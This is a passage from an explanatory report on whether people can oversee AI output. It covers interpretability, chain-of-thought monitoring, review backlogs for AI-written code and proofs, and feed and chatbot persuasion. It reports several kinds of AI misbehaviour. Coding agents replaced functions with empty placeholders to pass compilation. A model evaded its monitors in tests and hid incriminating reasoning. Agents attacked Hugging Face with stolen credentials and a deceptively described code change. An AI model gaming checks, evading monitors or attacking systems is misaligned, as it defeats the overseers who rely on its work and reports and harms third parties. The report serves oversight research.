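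Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can only show concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a trick in which a text contains hidden instructions for the model, appears as two separate words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three relate, and some readings make no sense to anyone. Misbehaviour that training had made automatic might not appear at all, just as the character count did not, so the researchers do not claim that watching these patterns is enough to detect a dangerous plan.

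Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses, with many false alarms. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation, and he says virtually no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to do so. As of late 2026, researchers can often name some of the concepts behind an answer and sometimes prove that those concepts mattered, but they can't fully explain why a large model did what it did.

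### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anyone who speaks the language can read it without special tools. It can also be part of the model's computation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns that the lens reads, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer at once, but its performance dropped considerably less if it could write out the steps, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text instead of in its internal numbers.

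A model's account of its own work can be wrong. Dehaene and colleagues point to earlier research at Anthropic, published in 2025, which showed that what a model reports about how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. Claude combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schoolbooks. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of examples, and nothing in its training forced the two to match.

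*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025, provides one of the clearest measurements of how often this happens. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had evidently influenced it, and they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

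These figures come from models that their makers have long since replaced, and from questions that a model may be able to answer without writing anything out. On a harder task, a model would need the written steps more, so they might reveal more. The figures show that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive reason, but they don't measure how often this happens in today's systems.

Companies tend instead to measure monitorability, which is how well a person or program can detect what the model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still reveal a plan to cheat. Several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

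OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, states that monitorability decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, then OpenAI's most capable released model, has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests where OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, the monitors missed what it was doing. The more detailed model card, which The Stack quotes, calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease" and reports that it occurred at most output lengths.

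OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it asked the model to evade detection, and it found no evidence that the model reasons in a hidden code. It also reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags depend on reading the chain of thought, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour in a model whose chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check its models that do not rely on the chain of thought.

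Some model designs could leave less written reasoning for people to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send their internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Such a model can do more reasoning between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to push for an industry standard on monitorability.

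Nanda reaches a similar view for technical reasons. A model writes out its steps because it can do only a limited amount of computation between one word and the next, and larger models can do more. He does not think that monitoring the chain of thought will work forever, and regards tools such as the lens as a backup. These tools could also fail, because a model trained to reason mostly in numbers might develop internal patterns that no longer correspond to human words.

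### Vocabulary among groups of agents

Horvitz and West's worry that agents might drift away from human language got some support in September 2026, though less than the headlines implied. Emergence AI, a New York company, runs groups of agents together in a simulated society for weeks. *Emergence World* describes the platform as a way to study behaviour for long enough that small changes add up. The company published the results of its second season on 15 September.

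According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), the agents began to invent phrases within days without being told to, and other agents adopted them. Agents running on DeepSeek's models called a bot that makes tools for others a "forge-smith". Agents running on Anthropic's models used "name-first" to praise an agent that put its name to a statement and took responsibility for it. Agents running on Mistral's models warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would judge them by their past behaviour. That phrase appeared more than 5,000 times.

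People could decode most of the article's examples, which contradicts its headline. One agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold hand" was apparently an independent reviewer, so the phrase describes a study that became more accurate with each of three reviews. The exception is a DeepSeek agent's sentence in which "demurrage" plus "oral memory" equals "a valve that can't be ghosted". The article explains that the agents used "demurrage" for a tax on idle wealth, but it doesn't explain the rest of the sentence.

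The article presents these lines as particularly cryptic, so they don't show how much of the ordinary conversation people could follow. Emergence could test this by giving a random sample of messages to readers who had not watched the experiment and asking them to predict what the agents did next. On the available evidence, the agents' vocabulary resembles professional jargon or school slang. An outsider needs a glossary and some patience to understand it, which is easier when the company has a record of every message, but a supervisor who has to step in within seconds has no glossary and no time to work out what the messages mean.

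Quadir reports on a 2025 study by City St George's, University of London and the IT University of Copenhagen, in which groups of language-model agents developed shared social conventions through interaction alone. Pairs of agents repeatedly picked a name from a list and earned points if they picked the same one, until most of the group had settled on a single name. The researchers could easily see which name had won, but they could not have found the reason for the group's choice by examining any single agent, because the choice arose from a long series of chance meetings.

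### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers the best evidence that people can learn some of what looks incomprehensible. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that chess players did not yet have.

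Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated its preferred line of play from worse lines it had considered and rejected. This gave them many candidate concepts, and they kept only those that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the program chose the right moves more often after training on positions that illustrated it. It counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could express it better than patterns from human games.

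Four leading grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by between about 6 and 42 percentage points. They had seen only AlphaZero's moves, with no explanation in words. Some of these moves sacrificed material or gave up a natural-looking position for an advantage much later in the game.

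The sample was tiny, with only 12 to 16 puzzles in each round, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer. There was also no comparison group that solved the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The study is good evidence that such teaching can work, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The AlphaZero experiment still counts against treating incomprehensibility as a fixed property of a system. Before it, the grandmasters could have examined every parameter of AlphaZero without learning anything about chess. A method for picking out one idea at a time and a set of well-chosen examples helped them learn. The result also partly answers Humphreys and Alvarado's question about permanently unknowable representations, since people could learn at least a few of the unfamiliar ones.

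Schut and colleagues discarded the concepts they could not teach to another program, so their experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could ever learn. The people they taught were also among the best chess players in the world, with time to study and good reason to trust AlphaZero's moves. A loan officer who wants to learn from a credit model has no such assurance, because a pattern she doesn't recognise might be a real insight into who repays or a prejudice in the bank's old records.

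## What happens when AI produces more than people can check?

Even when people can understand everything an AI system produces, they still need enough time to check it. The amount they can check is the number of reviewers times the hours each one works times their reading speed. Suppose two programmers each check 400 lines of code an hour for eight hours a day, or 6,400 lines between them. If their colleagues write 5,000 lines a day, the reviewers keep up. If AI tools double the output to 10,000 lines, 3,600 lines a day go unchecked. After 20 working days the backlog is 72,000 lines, which would take both reviewers more than eleven days to clear if nobody wrote anything new.

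The team can hire reviewers, write less, or leave some of the output unread and rely on other checks. Software developers have gone furthest in relying on other checks, and they keep unusually good records of who read what.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs software written in the language JavaScript, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents rewrite it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing his employer's product.

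If we assume a reading speed of 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days, to read as many lines as the original code contained. Reading speed varies with the difficulty of the code, but someone twice as fast would still need 84 days. The new code was also longer than the old. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 for each of the 11 days, and 29 people reading full-time at the assumed rate would have been needed to keep up. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person more than three hours to read.

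Sumner read much of the code himself, with the old and new versions side by side, but he relied mainly on automated checks. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and Rust's rules exclude many mistakes in handling memory. It reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. Bun also had a large collection of tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with the correct one. The tests are written in a third language, so the same ones worked on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on six platforms and he had made sure that none was being skipped.

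Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, without seeing the author's reasoning and with instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught a mistake the compiler had missed, which would have released the same piece of memory twice.

Agents can pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which also compile. He noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Tests would also have caught a missing function, but only if one of them used it.

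The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team has fixed all of them. One broke because of a line of code that looked almost the same in both languages, so a tired human reader could easily have missed the problem too. The line always ran in Zig, but Rust removed it from the published version of the program and kept it in the version that developers use for testing.

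In July, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He took this as a sign that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. This is good evidence that the port works in everyday use, though a rare security flaw could go undetected through both the tests and months of use.

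A port is also easier to check than a new program, because the old program shows what the ported one should do and people had already spent years writing the tests. When an AI writes a new program, it may also write the tests. If it has misunderstood the task, faulty code may pass because the tests contain the same mistake.

### When a company's output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work at an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared version. The company gave the researchers records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

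Developers started using AI tools at different times. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays or pressure from management. The study was still not a randomised trial, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

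Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute a smaller rise, of about 1.46 times, to AI in their main estimate, and some of their other methods give smaller estimates. Reviewers faced the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

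| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that went unreviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

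He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat". The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. They also found no sign that developers had to fix more bugs in the week or two after merging AI-written code. These measures are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because at least one of them should have worsened if much of the new code had broken the product within days.

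The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence about slower damage. The merge rate shows how many changes passed review, and the company had begun letting AI tools review and sometimes approve the code. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A billing function that rounds wrongly for a few customers would count as a success on both measures for as long as nobody complained. So would code that works but that nobody can modify a year later. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss such problems.

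Reviewers at this company did not simply wave AI-written code through. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. People had less time to review all the code, whether a person or an AI had written it.

The evidence from public code projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories from 224 AI organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. This gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor had submitted, so a few prolific people probably caused it. The rate fell below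 30 per cent among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. However, it was only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the shortfall.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect projects to check outsiders' work most closely. Some of those changes may have been trivial, but projects cannot know which ones without reviewing them.

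### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

AI tools also find flaws in existing software. The people who maintain the software then have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how many were confirmed and fixed.

Suppose the volunteers on a small project have 40 hours a month, and need two hours to check a report and six to fix a real flaw. If they get eight reports a month and half are real, they spend 16 hours checking and 24 fixing, and just keep up. If AI tools raise that to 20 reports of the same quality, checking takes all 40 hours and they fix nothing. The volunteers now know of ten real flaws a month instead of four, but their users are less safe. An attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaws, which also makes it hard to decide whether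 to publish them.

People have less to check when the system that finds bugs also does more of the work that follows. After the port, Sumner's team set up a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of strange inputs to make it fail. When the fuzzer finds a bug, it passes it to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a repair for people to review. By July the fuzzer had run parts of Bun 100 billion times, and this had led to about 15 pull requests, few enough for most teams to read.

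However, Bun has paid staff and access to Anthropic's models. A volunteer who maintains widely used software alone may get reports from dozens of strangers, some of which neither reproduce the failure nor include a fix. Sumner's figures show that a well-equipped team can keep its queue of reports short when it controls the tool that generates them, but not that maintainers in general can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

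### 722 manuscripts

Research proofs in mathematics are hard to check, even though a correct proof settles a question permanently. Only a few specialists can read a typical one, and they cannot run it to see whether it works.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some famous problems among the claims, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how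 hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and they usually need months or years to check results of that size.

About 42 per cent of the main results come with a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have formal proofs and human readers must check the other 216. Even at one a month, a single specialist would need 18 years to check them. The model needed about 650 hours of computing to produce them, at three hours each, and OpenAI could spread that work over many machines.

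A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step. Most people who write them now use Lean, a language with its own checker. A simple example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first has to state precisely what this means: if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then there is a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The proof proposes k = m + n and gives two steps:

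a + b = 2m + 2n

2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

The checker accepts the first line because it only replaces a and b with what they equal, and the second because it follows from a rule of arithmetic that Lean already contains. If the second line were mistakenly written as 2(m − n), it would match no rule and the checker would reject the proof. It checks a proof with a million steps the same way, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

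A proof checker such as Lean cannot verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. The statement is then trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and the file might still be titled "Goldbach's conjecture". Real mistakes are subtler. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

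noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses what such a certificate leaves to the human reader in connection with an earlier release. In August OpenAI published ten results on 249 pages, and its model had written formal proofs for all ten, as the company explains in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. If the model also writes the formal statement, a mathematician has to compare it with the claim in ordinary language. This is still a huge saving, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. But between August and October OpenAI's output went from ten results to hundreds, and the share with formal proofs fell from all of them to less than half.

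On 7 October, a day after the larger release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving the 719 that Techno-Science counts. It also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the collection, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day. The quick corrections show that open publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Outsiders can also see what changed, because OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public.

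OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI formed the panel, which is independent. The panel had asked AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing power along with their results. According to International Business Times Australia, OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts, and the panel has not endorsed the results.

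The start-up Axiom Math releases its results more slowly. Its software writes a Lean proof, a separate checker verifies every step, and human mathematicians then write an article explaining it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted such work by May. Axiom can publish only as fast as people can write and referee the articles, so it is unlikely to match a release of 372 families. But at least a few people have understood each result by the time it appears.

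### The messages from the Hugging Face attack

Investigators have no equivalent of Lean for finding out what a large group of AI agents did. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

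METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes more material than its three researchers could have read in six eight-hour days. The agents' message board contained 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which made up over 70,000 separate messages and files. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 175 hours, and the researchers had 144 hours between them. There were also about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript had contained only one million tokens, one person reading at an ordinary pace would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

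So the researchers had other AI agents do most of the reading. These agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the records for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most. The researchers tried to check samples of it but frequently had to accept the agents' claims without verifying them.

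They caught several mistakes, some only after a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

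Sampling worked better for simple questions. The researchers checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough to estimate a common property like this, but if only one message in 10,000 had revealed an important plan, the sample would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including such a message.

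The researchers think an investigation like theirs would have been impossible in the time they had without AI, but they trust their findings less than those on simpler incidents that people can study by hand. They could understand the resulting account but not fully verify it. Mathematicians, by contrast, can verify a formal proof without understanding it.

### Verified but not understood

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. The Princeton panel called OpenAI's October release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the results and fit them into existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

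For some purposes, it hardly matters if people never understand a proof. An engineer who needs a certain inequality can rely on it once a proof-checking program has accepted the proof and somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the one she needs. Mathematicians have come to accept Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, after some controversy in the 1970s.

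The mathematician William Thurston discussed that example in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the computer's work did not explain it. Doubts about whether the theorem was true had little to do with it. In his view, the point of mathematics is to help people understand it, and producing true statements is only part of that.

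Thurston's argument is practical as well as a matter of taste. The idea behind one proof often helps to solve other problems, and a mathematician who has grasped it can say what would change if the assumptions were slightly different. Beisbart's imaginary scientist Susan, who had checked every calculation in a simulation, could not do that. Understanding also matters for verification. Suppose an AI system proves one theorem, uses it to prove a second, and continues like this for years while people explain none of them. Lean could confirm each step. The one check it leaves to people is whether a formal statement means what its title claims, and eventually no human would know the new concepts well enough to do that.

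People can avoid this outcome if explanations keep up with what AI produces. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas by studying its moves, without any explanation in words, and a language model can at least try to provide one. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on major results. So far it has published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families.

In software, not understanding the code becomes a problem when somebody has to change it. Sumner had the agents closely copy the structure of the old program, so that engineers who knew the Zig version could find their way around the Rust one. The company that He and colleagues studied has no such guide to its new code. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written, and nearly a third got no human review. When unreviewed code fails, the engineer who repairs it may be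 the first person to read it closely.

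## Does AI control over information change what people believe?

AI systems that select posts for a feed or write a chatbot's messages may influence what people believe, because users rarely check what they see. Programmers, by contrast, can at least test code they cannot read in full.

As with trust in chatbots, researchers need more than a single survey to separate cause from effect. They can do it with randomised experiments, which assign people to different feeds or conversations by chance. If the groups are large enough, a later difference in their opinions is probably due to what they saw.

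### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best test of a real feed took place on X in the summer of 2023. Without X's help, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before, and the rest had been using the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

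The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their old feed.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
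| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. A change of 5.5 points means about one person in 18 gave a different answer. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the sample past about 5 per cent of the other participants. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on these opinions, although that comparison included three times as many people and an effect of the same size would very probably have been detected.

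Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other (affective polarisation). The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Users can go back to the chronological "Following"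 feed, but the algorithm has already influenced whom they follow.

People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated than the others. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they can't rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. They also tested an algorithm that X has since replaced. Wiedemann suspects that the new one favours right-wing populists, which fits what Gauthier and colleagues found in the old one, but nobody can infer the new algorithm's political tilt from data collected in 2023. Musk may not have caused the tilt in the old one, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

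### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiment on X compared whole feeds, so it could not show which posts had changed people's minds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues addressed this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) by moving a single kind of post and leaving the rest alone. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

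In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that sent the political posts in their feeds to a language model. The model checked them for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of an average feed. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added about 11 a day for others.

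Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", and users who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Each result on its own is only just statistically significant, but the two shifts are in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each shift equals roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder as they scrolled, but that effect had disappeared by the final survey.

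About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. That makes this kind of influence hard to resist, because a user who sees many angry posts can't tell whether the country has become angrier or somebody has changed the ranking.

A larger experiment suggests that such effects last but stay small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Some promoted news from reliable sources or posts likely to appeal to supporters of both parties. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. That is no more than Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, so the effect probably doesn't keep growing. However, the two studies used slightly different measures,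 and the browser extension that changed the rankings didn't work on phones. Stray and colleagues found no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

### Why the 2020 experiments found so little

For several years, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms hardly affect political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One experiment gave some users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes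 another experiment, which involved 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, some of them saw less from people and pages that shared their politics, but this did not make them less polarised.

Meta's involvement is unlikely to explain these results. The company could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not censor the findings, according to the academics' own summary, CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

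The experiment on X offers a better explanation. The chronological-feed experiment switched off an algorithm that people had already been using, and switching off the algorithm on X had no effect either. If the algorithm had influenced whom people followed, they would still see posts from those accounts after it was switched off. The 2020 experiments are therefore good evidence that a few months without the algorithm do not change people's politics, but weak evidence that the algorithm never influenced them.

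An experiment's results also depend on what it changes and what it measures. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people more untrustworthy content but fewer insults. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the hostile posts. Party loyalty and affective polarisation, which also did not change in the X experiment, probably shift more slowly than opinions about recent news.

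Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, so the comparison group was not using the normal algorithm. This may have hidden part of the normal algorithm's effect. Finally, the algorithm may affect X and Facebook users differently, because X users see more politics and fewer family photos. To settle this, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who had not been using it.

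All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians and journalists would start writing posts that suited the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect in that case. This seems plausible, but an experiment on individual users can't test it.

### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can move opinions much further in one conversation than a new ranking does in weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. The experiments covered 707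 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Conversations in the typical set-up moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the shift was 11.8 points. The conversation itself contributed to the effect, since a 200-word message written by the same model moved people much less.

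In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Across all the set-ups, the number of checkable claims the model made explained 44 per cent of the variation in how persuasive it was.

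The researchers used AI to check 466,769 of these claims and had professional fact-checkers verify a sample of the ratings. About 81 per cent were accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. When GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

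| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate claims and starts making false ones.

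A campaign wouldn't need the largest models either. The researchers had a small open-source model generate a dozen possible replies, and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The small model was then at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

### More claims than anyone can check

If a chatbot makes 22 claims in nine minutes and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 44 minutes, almost five times as long as the conversation. Software teams face the same shortage of review capacity, but here the reviewer is one person who has no tests to run and may only have wanted to chat.

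Checking a few claims can miss the false ones. If 7 of the 22 are false, somebody who checks three at random has about a 30 per cent chance of finding that all three are true, and may then trust the rest. Fact-checking also does not reveal what a chatbot has left out. Even if every claim were true, the person would have heard 22 points for one side and perhaps none for the other.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that people could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether people felt the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). People felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

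The researchers suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade more people, but the experiments do not show which is right. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If this last reason is correct, a chatbot gains influence from the number of claims it makes, including those nobody has thought about.

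### Debate champions and canvassers

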